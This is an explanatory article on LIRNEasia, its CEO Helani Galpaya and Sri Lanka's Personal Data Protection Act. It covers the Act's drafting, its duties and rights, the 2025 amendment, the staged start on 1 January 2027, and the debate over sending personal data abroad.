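# Helani Galpaya and LIRNEasia on data governance and Sri Lanka's Personal Data Protection Act

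## Who is Helani Galpaya, and what does Sri Lanka's data protection law require?

Helani Galpaya is the chief executive officer of LIRNEasia, a research organisation in Colombo, Sri Lanka, that works on digital and other infrastructure policy in Asia and the Pacific. Since 2019 LIRNEasia has commented on Sri Lanka's general law on personal data, the *Personal Data Protection Act, No. 9 of 2022*. Parliament amended that law through the *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act, No. 22 of 2025*, and "the Act" below means the amended text. The Act creates a regulator, the Data Protection Authority of Sri Lanka ("the Authority"). On its website, the Authority describes Sri Lanka as the first country in South Asia to pass a separate data protection law.

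According to LIRNEasia's biography page, *Helani Galpaya*, Galpaya studied computer science at Mount Holyoke College and technology and policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and worked at Citibank, Merrill Lynch and the consultancy Booz. She then joined the ICT Agency of Sri Lanka (ICTA), the state technology agency, to work on e-Sri Lanka, a World Bank programme. ICTA's general counsel later led the drafting of the Act. Galpaya's research covers internet access, human rights online, changes in work, and the governance of platforms, data and algorithms.

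Much of Galpaya's recent public speaking concerns AI. In August 2026, she spoke to state auditors from small island countries (Ameresekere, 2026, *LIRNEasia CEO Helani Galpaya at the SIDS SAIs Symposium in the Maldives*). Two months earlier, at a conference in New Delhi, she proposed that emerging economies provide shared resources for AI developers, including a public data repository (Sudusinghe, 2026, *LIRNEasia CEO Helani Galpaya at the Launch of State of India's Digital Economy Report*).

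Her colleagues write most of LIRNEasia's work on data law, and she does not necessarily share their views. The main authors are Rohan Samarajiva, the founder and chair; Ashwini Natesan, a research fellow; Chiranthi Rajapakse, who wrote the Sri Lanka country report with Natesan; and Pranesh Prakash, whom LIRNEasia's *D4DAsia Archives* list as co-principal investigator of the regional project that produced the report.

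LIRNEasia is a non-profit company that opened its office in 2004. According to its *People Archive*, it has fifteen staff in Colombo and more than 30 researchers and consultants elsewhere. The organisation calls itself "pro-poor, pro-market", so a reader can expect it to consider what a rule costs small firms as well as whom it protects. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a state-owned corporation, funds the data governance work, and the reports carry a notice that their views are not necessarily IDRC's. *LIRNEasia leads new Asia Observatory on Responsible AI Innovations for Development* (Perera, 2026) describes a three-year AI policy network that began in February 2026 with money from IDRC and the British foreign ministry.

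### The D4DAsia project

The regional project, "Harnessing Data for Democratic Development in South and Southeast Asia" (D4DAsia), covers data governance, meaning the laws, policies, institutions and practices that determine how people and organisations collect, share, protect and delete data. *Data Governance Framework* (Natesan and Rajapakse, 2025) lists nine publications: country reports on India, Indonesia, Nepal, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Thailand, a study of data protection in South Korea, and a synthesis that compares the countries.

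The Sri Lanka report classifies rules by how they affect public access to data. Right-to-information laws and open data policies increase access, while privacy, security and copyright rules reduce it. Natesan and Rajapakse add that reducing access is not bad in itself, since privacy depends on it. This classification is useful because it places privacy law alongside the transparency laws it may conflict with.

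The project has six research questions. Several concern who drafted the laws, what expertise they had, and how receptive they were to criticism. Another is whether governments with little administrative capacity simplified their laws or tolerated incomplete implementation. That question is especially relevant to Sri Lanka, because the Act's main duties begin only on 1 January 2027, under the Gazette of Sri Lanka's *Order under subsection (3) of Section 1* (2026). In *Harnessing data for democratic development in South and Southeast Asia*, a presentation to South Asian telecom regulators, Hayat (2025) concluded from the comparison that European Union rules are often inappropriate for developing countries, whose governments and companies differ in their ability to carry them out.

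Natesan and Rajapakse studied Sri Lanka by combining legal and policy analysis with interviews of selected stakeholders. They did most of the research in late 2023 and early 2024 and added some later developments before publication in October 2025. The Speaker of Parliament certified the amending law on 30 October 2025, so their report largely describes the Act as it stood before the changes. The Act and the amending law are better guides to the current requirements.

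### Basic concepts

Suppose a clinic in Kandy keeps its patient records on a system run by an outside software firm. The patients are the data subjects, the people the data is about. The clinic is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the records. The firm is a processor, because it handles the records on the clinic's behalf. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, from collecting and storing to consulting and erasing.

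The Act gives a similar example of a hospital that stores patient records on another company's cloud platform. A data scientist on the hospital's payroll is an employee of the controller, not a controller or processor. But roles depend on what each party does with the data. If the software firm in Kandy began to analyse the records for its own purposes, the Act would treat it as a controller for that use, with a controller's duties.

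If the clinic replaces names with codes and keeps the key in another file, the pseudonymised records are still personal data because someone can reconnect them to patients. The Act does not cover anonymised records, from which the clinic has permanently removed every identifier.

### How the Act was drafted

ICTA's explainer, *Personal Data Protection Act No: 09 of 2022*, gives the official chronology. The Ministry of Digital Infrastructure started the process in February 2019. A committee of public- and private-sector members, chaired by ICTA's general counsel, published a framework that June. Seven rounds of public consultation followed, and the committee received more than 30 written submissions from individual experts, multinational corporations, international bodies and domestic organisations. A separate panel led by a former Supreme Court judge and a law professor reviewed the committee's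 work.

According to the drafting agency's own account, the Cabinet approved an October 2019 draft in principle, the Attorney General's review then took 18 months and led to several new versions, and the Speaker certified the law on 19 March 2022. The figures show that outsiders had repeated chances to comment, but not how much their comments changed the text.

The drafters consulted guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, the Council of Europe's data protection convention, and laws or bills from Britain, Singapore, Australia, Mauritius, California and India. The strongest influence was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Natesan and Rajapakse find that the Act closely follows the GDPR in several respects, including the grounds on which an organisation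 may process data. The two laws differ in details that matter a good deal in practice.

### Scope and lawful bases

The Act applies to processing that takes place wholly or partly in Sri Lanka, and to any controller or processor resident or incorporated there. It also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Sri Lanka or monitor their behaviour there. It exempts purely personal and household use. If another statute on protecting personal data conflicts with the Act, the Act prevails.

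The Act counts deceased people as data subjects, whereas the GDPR leaves their data to member states' national laws. An heir can exercise the person's rights for ten years after the death, so a deceased patient's daughter could ask the Kandy clinic for her father's record.

Every controller needs a lawful basis, a ground on which the Act permits the processing. For ordinary personal data there are six, and one is enough:

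- consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous
- a contract with the data subject
- a legal obligation
- an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or safety
- a task in the public interest, or the exercise of legal powers
- the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the data subject's interests override them.

The Act's list of legal bases for processing personal data is nearly the same as the GDPR's, but the Act gives the state more freedom. The legal powers it recognises include those under "any circular, direction or code issued by the government", so an administrative circular can be the basis for processing. Unlike the GDPR, the Act also does not bar public authorities from relying on legitimate interests when they perform their official tasks.

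A second list of grounds covers special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The clinic can rely on the ground for diagnosis and treatment by a licensed health professional, so it doesn't need separate consent to keep a medical record. It does need consent before sending patients promotional messages.

Unlike the GDPR, the Act also places all data about children under sixteen in the special categories. Contract and legitimate interests are not grounds for processing data in these categories. A private tutor who keeps a register of fifteen-year-olds would therefore usually need consent, which for a child must come from a parent or guardian.

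### Duties of controllers and processors

A controller must define a specific purpose and not use the data in ways incompatible with it. Use for archives, research or statistics counts as compatible with the original purpose. The data must be adequate, relevant, proportionate and accurate, and the controller may keep it in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. Controllers must also secure the data, with measures such as encryption and access controls, and tell people what data they collect, why and on what legal basis they collect it, who they share it with and how long they keep it.

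Section 12 requires each controller to show that it meets these obligations by running a "data protection management programme" with records, internal oversight and a way to receive complaints. The programme must suit the size and sensitivity of the controller's work, so a small clinic's could be much simpler than a telecom operator's.

The clinic may hire only a software firm that provides suitable safeguards, and must bind it through a contract (or a written law) that sets out the purpose, the duration and the types of data. The firm must follow the clinic's written instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, and allow audits. If it passes work to a subcontractor, it is responsible to the clinic for the subcontractor's failures. Section 26 adds conditions if the firm stores the records abroad. Some riskier uses also require an impact assessment, a written study of the dangers to the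 people concerned.

After a data breach, the controller must notify the Authority. The Act leaves the deadline and the circumstances that require notice to the Authority's rules, whereas the GDPR sets a general deadline of 72 hours.

Ministries and government departments must appoint a data protection officer. The requirement also covers organisations whose core business involves large-scale monitoring or large-scale use of special categories of personal data, and others whose processing the Authority identifies as risky. The 2025 amendment removed the automatic requirement for public corporations and allowed an outside contractor to fill the post. It also changed the officer's job from ensuring compliance to advising on it, which makes the organisation's own responsibility clearer.

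### Rights of data subjects

People can ask a controller for access to their data and for corrections. They can ask for erasure if the processing was unlawful, if they have withdrawn consent, or if a law or court requires it. They can also object to processing based on the public interest or legitimate interests, and ask for a review of some fully automated decisions. The Act does not include the GDPR's right to data portability, which lets a person take data from one service to another in a reusable format.

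The 2022 text gave controllers 21 working days to answer a request and allowed regulations to set fees. The amendment changed the period to one month, extendable to three months in total, which matches the GDPR's time limits. It also made requests free unless the Authority's rules provide otherwise.

Controllers can refuse a request on grounds that include national security, criminal investigations, the rights of others, and the "technical and operational feasibility" of acting on it. The last ground can be read broadly, so a clinic might be able to refuse because its own files are badly organised. The controller must record its reasons, and the patient can appeal to the Authority and then, within thirty days of the Authority's decision, to the Court of Appeal.

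### The Authority, penalties and exemptions

The President appoints the Authority's board of five to seven members, chooses its chair, and may remove the chair for stated reasons. The Authority can investigate complaints, question people under oath, and enter premises and seize records where it reasonably believes that processing poses an imminent risk to people's rights. The minister responsible must approve the Authority's rules before they take effect, and rules on data subjects' rights also go to Parliament. In July 2026 Anura Kumara Dissanayake signed the commencement order as both President and minister, so he held the power to appoint the board and to approve the Authority's rules.

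Under the Act, the Authority can penalise a controller or processor only for disobeying a directive. Before issuing one, it must hold an inquiry and hear the controller or processor. The directive can order it to stop processing, put matters right or compensate a victim. The penalty is up to 10 million rupees for each failure to comply, or about US$33,000 at 300 rupees to the dollar, and repeat failures bring an additional penalty of double the amount. Directors and responsible managers are also liable unless they prove that they did not know of the failure or took all due care. The GDPR's maximum is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Sri Lankan maximum is negligible for a large foreign platform, and an order to stop processing is the more serious threat.

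Section 40 allows exemptions only if another law creates them. An exemption must respect the essence of fundamental rights, be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, and serve a listed aim: national security, defence, public safety, public health, economic and financial stability, judicial independence, the investigation and punishment of crime, or the protection of rights such as free expression and access to information.

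The wording resembles the GDPR's, but the constitutional setting is different. As Natesan and Rajapakse explain, Sri Lankan courts can review a bill only before it becomes law. They test it against the Constitution, not against an earlier statute such as the Act. Section 40 may therefore help a judge read an unclear exemption narrowly, but it could do little to stop Parliament from explicitly granting a broad one.

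## What did LIRNEasia say about the law, and why has it been so slow to take effect?

LIRNEasia commented on the drafters' framework in July 2019, about a month after the committee published it. It already had a working relationship with ICTA, the drafting agency. According to LIRNEasia's *Healthcare data protection in Sri Lanka* (2019), ICTA had asked it in 2018 for a discussion paper on patient data, which the two organisations produced together.

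A fuller public argument followed in December 2021, after the government gazetted the bill. LIRNEasia's web notice *Implications of data protection bill for individuals, businesses and innovation* (2021) links to the 2019 comments and to an article of the same title in the Daily FT (2021), a Colombo business newspaper. LIRNEasia's *An assessment of Sri Lanka's Personal Data Protection Bill* (2021) announced a second article for readers in Bangladesh, which was preparing its own law. A version for Indian readers, The Wire's *Lessons India Can Draw From Sri Lanka's Efforts With Data Protection Legislation*, shares much of the Daily FT text and names Rohan Samarajiva as its author, so the argument is his and not necessarily Galpaya's.

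### A law to fit local conditions

Samarajiva argued that the best data protection law is the one that suits local conditions, even if another is technically better. He said Sri Lankan firms that wanted outsourced office work from Europe had lobbied for a law like the GDPR. They hoped for an adequacy decision, the European Union's official finding that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there. But a law of that type depends on an active regulator, and Sri Lanka rarely implements its well-drafted laws properly. He warned that an underfunded Authority would do little more than tick boxes for the European test, and that the country might fail it anyway.

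Samarajiva also estimated what an efficient regulator would cost. The New York Times had reported that all but three European authorities had annual budgets below 25 million euros. He treated that sum, more than five billion rupees, as the minimum, and doubted that the Treasury would provide even a fraction of it. This inference is weak because the budgets of European regulators do not show what a country of about 22 million people needs. The Daily FT's *Personal Data Protection Act passed* (2022), a follow-up article that reuses much of his text, lowered the benchmark to about $10 million, or 2.5 billion rupees, the first-year budget of California's new privacy agency. The main worry still applies, since the Treasury was unlikely to pay either amount.

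Samarajiva expected small businesses to bear the heaviest costs. He gave the example of a cake supplier who keeps customers' birthdays, addresses and preferences in a spreadsheet and who, he said, would have to appoint a qualified data protection officer. This overstates the requirement, which applies mainly to large-scale or risky processing outside government. The cake supplier would still need a lawful basis for using the data, reasonable security and a way to answer customers' requests.

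The drafters had already made one concession to small firms by dropping a duty to register with the Authority. The GDPR has no general registration duty either. Samarajiva praised the decision to drop it, writing that many small firms would have ignored the duty, as would global internet companies, which had ignored a similar demand from Nepal. But registration fees fund regulators in many countries, so dropping the duty left the Authority more dependent on the Treasury, the weakness he feared most.

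He was sceptical about consent too. Few people read the notices they agree to, and a phone company can satisfy the law by putting broad wording in its customer contracts. He thought consent was especially hard to apply to data that a service generates as a by-product, such as a phone's location.

### Did the comments change the Act?

Parliament passed the bill on 9 March 2022 with amendments made during the debate, two of which addressed objections in the December article. One gave private companies several new grounds for sending data abroad, including consent and contract. The other meant that companies in which the state holds shares, such as SriLankan Airlines, no longer counted as public authorities. The follow-up article praised the drafters for listening and welcomed provisions that gave the Authority more autonomy. But the Act kept the rules on consent, stated purposes and data protection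 officers, as well as the Authority's reliance on the Treasury, and the article concluded that it still did not fit local conditions.

In November 2022 LIRNEasia published *Evaluating Policy Influence with Process Tracing*, a study of how its written comments had affected the Act and of media coverage of its interventions. Process tracing is a method for explaining a single outcome. The researcher sets out the steps by which a suspected cause would have produced the outcome, then looks for evidence at each step that other explanations could not easily account for. A clause that matches a comment is only weak evidence of influence, because someone else may have asked for the same thing, but a drafter's note citing the comment would be much stronger evidence.

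It is hard to credit any one organisation with the changes, because the drafters heard from many and, as Natesan and Rajapakse note, the outcomes of the consultations remain unpublished. LIRNEasia was also judging its own success, and it depends on grants in this field and had worked with the drafting agency. It was probably one of several influences on the text, but the match between its objections and the late amendments does not show that it was the decisive one.

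### The regulator's independence and the press

The anti-corruption group Transparency International Sri Lanka (TISL) raised different objections. In a statement that Sri Lanka Brief published for the March 2022 debate, it warned that the bill put a "government controlled" body in charge, with too little protection from political interference. That body could investigate where a controller had obtained data and penalise anyone who disobeyed it, which could put pressure on newspapers to reveal their sources. The digital rights group Access Now also published recommendations on the bill in *Nine Steps to Protect Our Data and Privacy in Sri Lanka* (2022).

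Jayantha Fernando, the former ICTA general counsel who led the drafting, later joined the Authority's board. He told Natesan and Rajapakse in an interview that the qualifications the Act requires of board members are an important step towards transparency. The two researchers also commend the removal of a reference to government control from an early draft. These points answer only part of TISL's criticism, because the President still appoints the board members, though the required qualifications narrow the choice.

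TISL also wanted the law to recognise journalism as a lawful reason to process data. Natesan had made a similar point in the Daily FT before the bill passed, arguing that news organisations are controllers because they decide how to use people's data, and that the bill had no exemption for the media. The GDPR requires member states to provide exemptions for journalism where they are needed to protect free expression.

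A Sri Lankan reporter could often rely on legitimate interests as the legal ground for publishing ordinary personal data. That ground does not cover data about health or political opinions, so a story about a minister's undisclosed illness would have a less certain legal basis. The 2022 follow-up article called it unrealistic to treat every journalist as a controller, and predicted that the Authority would concentrate on larger enterprises. Reporters would then depend on the regulator choosing not to pursue them. The justice minister had indicated openness to a further amendment, but Parliament added no journalism exemption when it amended the Act in 2025.

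### How long must a ministry keep a named record?

The Right to Information Act of 2016 requires public bodies to keep existing records for at least 10 years and new ones for at least 12. That rule can conflict with the storage limit in section 9 of the Personal Data Protection Act and the right to erasure in section 16. Natesan and Rajapakse ask whether a public body could delete an inquiry report because the person concerned had withdrawn consent.

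Suppose a ministry completes a misconduct inquiry in 2028 and clears the official involved. It must keep the report until at least 2040. In 2030, with section 16 in force, the official asks the ministry to erase it. Withdrawing consent would probably not help, because section 16 covers withdrawal only where the processing was based on consent, and a ministry investigating its own staff would normally rely on a legal duty or a public task. The official would have a better argument under section 9 that the purpose of the processing ended with the inquiry. The ministry could reply that the 2016 law obliges it to keep the report, or that it is archiving it in the public interest, which section 9 permits.

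If those replies failed, a court would have to compare the two Acts' priority clauses. The Right to Information Act prevails over any inconsistent written law. Under section 3, the data protection Act prevails over other laws on personal data and over inconsistent laws that govern a public authority. The official could add that the data protection Act is the later of the two. The Court of Appeal has ruled that the Right to Information Act overrides a law on asset declarations, but that law dates from 1975 and is older than the Right to Information Act.

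Natesan and Rajapakse think section 40 of the data protection Act, on exemptions, leaves the conflict unresolved because it does not state whether a retention rule from 2016 counts as an exemption created by another law.

The Morning reported that TISL had proposed an express exception so that the data protection law would not override the Right to Information Act. The 2022 follow-up article argued instead that neither law should always win and that the authorities should balance openness and privacy case by case. Case-by-case balancing works reasonably well for disclosure. The Court of Appeal, for example, upheld the release of officials' salaries at Litro Gas, a state-owned company. Balancing works less well for retention, because a ministry cannot recover a record it has already destroyed.

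Accounts differ on whether the drafters consulted the Right to Information Commission. In the Daily FT's *Data protection law will not stifle innovation*, ICTA lists the Commission's representatives among those who took part in discussions. But Commissioner Kishali Pinto-Jayawardena told Natesan and Rajapakse that the Commission had not been consulted when various laws were being drafted. Both accounts could be true if the discussions did not involve the wording. ICTA names nine people on the drafting committee, three of them from telecom operators and none from the Commission or the press.

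Fernando said the Authority would consult the information commissioners and appoint advisory committees to study such conflicts. In August 2026 the Authority still expected to form the committees, according to its *Personal Data Protection Circular* (2026). The Commission was trying to narrow the meaning of "record" because public bodies lacked storage space. A narrower meaning would also reduce the overlap between the two laws.

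### From the 2022 Act to the 2025 amendment

The Gazette of Sri Lanka's *Order under Subsection (5) of Section 1* (2023), signed by Ranil Wickremesinghe, then President and Minister of Technology, brought the provisions on the regulator, the Authority, into force first, on 17 July 2023. The board was appointed in August. A later order set 18 March 2025 as the start date for the main duties, individual rights and penalties, according to the Authority's *Personal Data Protection Act dates of operation announced*.

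Four days before that date, Wickremesinghe's successor, Anura Kumara Dissanayake, cancelled it through an order in the Gazette of Sri Lanka. In February, the Cabinet had authorised work on an amending bill. The Authority's *Cabinet nod for Personal Data Protection Amendment Bill to be presented* (2025) reports that the government considered the changes "essential" before the Act began to operate. One stated aim was to give organisations more choice of technology.

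The government published the amending bill on 27 March 2025. Critics complained that the government had not consulted the public first, and the Daily FT printed a letter from civil society groups asking Dissanayake to withdraw the bill (*Withdraw DPA (amendment) Bill placed on Gazette in March*, 2025). Parliament passed it on 21 October, and the Speaker certified it nine days later, according to the Ministry of Mass Media's *Speaker endorses the certificate on Personal Data Protection Amendment Bill* (2025).

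The amending Act made compliance easier by loosening the rules on sending data abroad, shortening the list of bodies that count as public authorities and removing a duty to consult the Authority about some high-risk processing. It also strengthened some individual rights, though those provisions have yet to take effect. Once they do, people will be able to seek review of fully automated decisions that affect their constitutional rights, such as equality, as well as rights under ordinary statutes. A controller that refuses a request will have to tell the person about the right to appeal. The Authority also gained an express power to issue guidelines.

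Natesan and Rajapakse described the bill rather than the final law. They were right that it removed the need for an adequacy decision and excluded public corporations from the definition of a public authority. They also reported that public authorities could not use certain exceptions for transfers abroad. The enacted section 26(3) has no such limit, although section 26(4) lets the government bar public authorities from sending prescribed categories of data abroad.

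The change to section 1 affects the timetable most. The minister may now bring the remaining provisions into force on any "date or dates", with no deadline. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Sri Lanka*, the original law had set deadlines, including one of March 2026 for the part on unsolicited messages.

### What starts on 1 January 2027?

The order of 22 July 2026 in the Gazette of Sri Lanka lists sections 2 and 3, Part I and Part III, but not Part II, on individual rights, or Part VII, on penalties. *Data Protection in Transition* (2026), by the law firm Neelakandan, lists the same provisions, as does the Authority's announcement in the Daily FT, *Data protection compliance regime takes effect on 1 Jan. 2027* (2026).

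| Provisions | Subject | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 2 and 3 | Scope and relation to other laws | 1 January 2027 |
| Part I | Lawful processing and controllers' basic duties | 1 January 2027 |
| Part II | Individual rights and appeals | None set |
| Part III | Data protection officers, breaches, impact assessments, transfers abroad | 1 January 2027 |
| Part IV | Unsolicited messages | None set |
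| Part V | The Authority | 17 July 2023 |
| Part VII | Penalties | None set |
| Parts VI, VIII, IX and X | Supporting and general provisions | 1 December 2023 |

From 1 January, unless another order follows, the clinic in Kandy will have to secure its records and tell patients how it uses them. But a patient will not be able to use the Act to demand a copy of a file, have a mistake corrected or appeal to the Authority if the clinic refuses. The clinic could rely on a patient's consent before the patient has the statutory right, under section 14, to withdraw it. The cleared official in the earlier example would have no right to request erasure, although section 9 would already limit how long the ministry could keep the report.

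Enforcement would also be incomplete. According to its circular, the Authority will investigate complaints and hear appeals only once the relevant provisions are in force. Without Part VII, it could not fine an organisation that disobeyed a directive. The amended section 26 complicates matters further by making compliance with Part II a condition of some transfers abroad.

A staged start could give controllers time to organise their records before requests arrive. But the July order sets no date for the next stage, and the amended Act does not require one. The Authority added to the uncertainty in its August circular by telling ministries to expect new dates "soon", although the gazette had already published the January date.

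### Was the warning about capacity right?

The Authority was slow to become a working organisation. It had a board in August 2023, but its *Personal Data Protection (Cadre Positions and Scheme of Recruitment) Rules* (2025), which set out its posts, salaries and recruitment scheme, appeared in the gazette only in October 2025. Later that year it still had to recruit a director general. According to Biometric Update's *Sri Lanka nods Personal Data Protection Act amendments*, Hans Wijayasuriya, the President's chief adviser on the digital economy, said the law would become fully operational once the Authority had staff. In August 2026 the Authority was still planning training for public officials, and its rules on breach notices were still in draft.

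Funding the Authority remains a problem. Fernando told Natesan and Rajapakse that it should generate revenue, and suggested that Sri Lanka copy the budget plans of countries such as the Philippines and Thailand. But penalties go to the government's general account, and there are no registration fees. DLA Piper lists a Fund of the Authority among the Act's provisions, while Natesan and Rajapakse found no specific fund, and any fund would still need a source of income.

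This record supports Samarajiva's warning, but a lack of capacity does not fully explain the delay. The government cancelled the March 2025 date because it wanted to change the law first, though it could have let the Act begin and amended it later. Even then, the Authority would have had to handle complaints and appeals without an approved staffing scheme, so enforcement would probably have been weak. The staffing delay may reflect political priorities as well as the shortage of public money after the 2022 economic crisis.

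Samarajiva predicted more specifically that a poorly funded Authority would do little beyond ticking boxes for Europe. That prediction remains untested because the Act's main duties have not yet taken effect.

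## Should personal data be free to leave the country?

Organisations that rent cloud storage often use servers in another country, which for a Sri Lankan customer may well be Singapore. Section 26 of the Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the conditions for sending personal data abroad. The 2022 version relied on officials to decide which countries were safe, but Parliament rewrote the section in 2025 to leave most of that judgment to the organisation sending the data.

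Suppose a ministry, a private hospital and a bank each want to store personal data on a cloud server in Singapore.

### The 2022 rule

The Act, as Parliament passed it in 2022, was much stricter with the ministry than with the other two. A public authority had to process personal data inside Sri Lanka unless it obtained two clearances. The Authority had to classify that type of data as suitable for processing abroad, after consulting the ministry and any body that supervised it. The minister responsible for data protection also had to approve Singapore through an adequacy decision, after comparing its law and enforcement with the Act's main duties and rights. This was data localization, a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country, with a narrow exception.

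The rule covered far more than ministries, because "public authority" included every statutory body and any institution created by a written law. A state university, or a state bank set up by its own statute, would have needed the same clearances.

The hospital and a private bank had more freedom. They could send data to any country with an adequacy decision. If Singapore had none, they could still use the server by adopting safeguards that the Authority recognised and that bound the Singapore company. Without those safeguards, they could rely on exceptions such as the patient's explicit consent.

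The Data Protection Authority had started to prepare for this system with its *Draft Directive on Classification of Categories of Personal Data for Public Authorities*, which identified data that a ministry could process abroad. The amendment removed the rule that the directive was meant to carry out.

### The 2025 rule

Sri Lanka's Parliament amended the section in October 2025 to abolish adequacy decisions. Any controller or processor may send personal data to any country if it ensures compliance with the Act's main duties and rights and adopts a legal instrument that commits the foreign recipient to protect the data. According to the Data Protection Authority's August circular to ministries, *Application of PDPA in the Public Sector* (2026), a draft directive recognises contractual clauses, codes of conduct, certifications and transfer impact assessments. The hospital could therefore sign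 suitable clauses with the cloud company and move its records without asking permission.

An organisation can skip these conditions in seven situations:

- the person has explicitly consented after learning of the risks
- a contract with the person makes the transfer necessary
- the transfer is necessary for a legal claim
- the transfer is necessary in the public interest
- the transfer is necessary in an emergency that threatens the person's life, health or safety
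- the data are only passing through Sri Lanka
- regulations allow the transfer on some other ground.

Under the 2022 text, private organisations could use the exceptions only when they had neither an adequacy decision nor safeguards. The amended text drops that condition, so the hospital could ask patients to sign a consent form instead of obtaining binding promises from the cloud company. Consent would be an awkward basis for a whole records system because some patients would refuse, but those who signed could lose the protection of those promises.

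The ministry now follows the same basic rule as the hospital, which was the amendment's stated aim. The Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Report of the Sectoral Oversight Committee on Science, Technology and Digital Transformation* (2025) explains that public bodies should be able to transfer data as banks and other private entities do. The text before the committee, the Gazette of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Bill* (2025), still barred public authorities from using the exceptions, but the enacted version allows them to.

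That late change gives ministries considerable freedom to transfer data abroad. The Act's definition of public interest includes processing that official authorities need for purposes set out in law, which covers most of a ministry's work. The ministry would still have to show that the transfer itself was necessary, which would be hard if a server in Colombo would work equally well.

The state still faces one special restriction. If the Authority or a public authority asks, the minister can list categories of personal data that public authorities may not send abroad. This reverses the earlier default, so a ministry's data may now leave the country unless the government has listed it. Public corporations and state-owned companies no longer count as public authorities, so the restriction would not apply to them.

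### Gaps in the new rule

Section 26 requires data exporters to ensure compliance with Part II, which covers individual rights. The July 2026 order in the Gazette of Sri Lanka set no start date for that part. The hospital could argue that it has no duties under Part II until the part takes effect. A patient could reply that sending the records abroad makes those duties apply early, so a hospital with a server in Singapore must answer access requests even though one with a server in Kandy need not. The hospital probably has the better argument, because the section requires compliance with the listed provisions only "as the case may be".

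The directive was still a draft in August 2026. Section 26 requires the Authority to issue it under section 33(c), a power to direct a "specific controller or processor", so a company could question whether a general directive under that power binds everyone.

### Extra conditions for banks

Section 26 applies to the bank as it does to the hospital, but the bank must also follow the technology-risk rules that the Central Bank of Sri Lanka sets for licensed banks in its *Banking Act Directions No. 16 of 2021*. Natesan and Rajapakse describe three of these rules that affect the Singapore plan.

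If the Central Bank has designated the bank as systemically important, the bank must keep a disaster recovery system in Sri Lanka for its critical information systems, including those that check customers' identities. The main server could be in Singapore, but a local system would have to be ready to take over.

The bank's board must also approve the location. It has to be satisfied that Singapore's legal and regulatory environment protects the bank, its customers, the Central Bank and the Sri Lankan courts. This resembles an adequacy decision, except that the bank's directors make it instead of a minister.

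Finally, the contract must let the Central Bank examine the cloud company's handling of customer data as if the work took place inside the bank. Sri Lankan courts must be able to obtain data directly or through the bank, and the company must cooperate with security tests, including simulated attacks.

Natesan and Rajapakse found that banks have trouble obtaining these terms because foreign cloud companies use standard contracts and do not negotiate them. A bank may have to choose between giving up the service and breaching the direction. The researchers object that the rules go beyond the Act and restrict processing abroad. They are right, but the rules also have a purpose beyond the Act's protection of customers' privacy. The Central Bank needs payments to continue after a failure and needs to inspect the banks it supervises, and no privacy clause would meet those needs.

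The rules are somewhat easier for foreign banks. The Central Bank of Sri Lanka's *Banking Act Directions No 1 of 2026* (2026), on outsourcing, let a bank incorporated abroad exclude its head office from the definition of an IT service provider if the bank complies with the technology-risk directions. A foreign bank's Colombo branch could therefore run on head office systems in Singapore with fewer outsourcing formalities than a local bank would face when hiring a cloud company.

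### The Singapore agreement and the draft cloud policy

Sri Lanka also has obligations on data transfers under its free trade agreement with Singapore, in force since May 2018. Article 9.9 lets each country regulate these transfers but requires it to allow them, including transfers of personal information, when they are part of the business of a covered investor or service supplier. Natesan and Rajapakse note that a country may depart from this requirement for a legitimate public policy objective, and that the definition of covered businesses excludes financial services.

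The agreement binds the two governments, so the hospital could not use it to avoid section 26. But if Sri Lanka banned private hospitals from using foreign servers, Singapore could object on behalf of its cloud companies, and Sri Lanka would have to justify the ban. The agreement excludes financial services, so the Central Bank has more freedom to set conditions for banks.

For the ministry, procurement rules could be more restrictive than the Act. In June 2025 the government published a draft strategy and a draft policy on cloud services. The strategy rejects relying only on government-owned data centres, but it aims to keep data within Sri Lankan legal jurisdiction, especially data from the public sector and critical industries. The draft policy sorts government data into five classes, from public to top secret, and would confine the most sensitive data to "Digital Sovereignty Zones", which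 are certified facilities inside Sri Lanka under exclusive Sri Lankan control.

Under these drafts, a ministry might be allowed to store a public register in Singapore but have to keep national security files in Sri Lanka. Hans Wijayasuriya, the President's adviser, similarly told Biometric Update that organisations could choose between resident, sovereign and public cloud services according to the data's sensitivity. The approach is sensible, but it depends on officials classifying data correctly. Natesan and Rajapakse point out that the government's draft security standards rely for classification on its 2013 data-sharing policy, which it never adopted.

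### LIRNEasia's case for open flows

LIRNEasia made its fullest case against localization in *Data Protection in an Interconnected World* (2021), its report on an online round table that Samarajiva moderated in mid-2021, when Sri Lanka's law was still a draft. According to the report, Facebook sponsored the series that included the round table. One of the six panellists was a Facebook privacy executive. The others included the data protection commissioner of Mauritius, digital rights advocates from Thailand and Pakistan, and Jayantha Fernando, who led the drafting of Sri Lanka's law.

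The report follows the Chatham House rule, which allows participants to repeat what they heard but not to identify who said it. Readers therefore cannot tell which arguments came from Facebook, which would bear the cost of localization in many countries. Galpaya is not listed as a participant, so there is no basis for attributing the arguments to her personally.

The central argument is that privacy depends on how an organisation handles data, not on where the server is. A well-run server in Singapore can be safer than a badly run one in Colombo. The law could attach protections to the person so that they apply wherever the data go, as the amended section 26 tries to do. The report recommends that governments give more weight to security and business continuity than to location.

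Participants also warned that small firms often depend on foreign software that they could not use if they had to store data locally. They said many of these firms also lack the technical means to separate sensitive data from the rest. They added that some countries have no data centres with the highest level of backup, and that storing everything in a few local facilities could attract criminals and foreign spies.

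The report also raises a human rights objection, that local storage can make it easier for a government to monitor its own citizens. One participant said that Pakistan's government had frequently asked internet providers for data held on local delivery networks, and that this had a chilling effect on journalists. Natesan and Rajapakse describe how the Sri Lankan state has used telecommunications law to block social media and news websites. This is censorship rather than access to stored data, but it is a reason to be cautious about giving the state more control over digital infrastructure.

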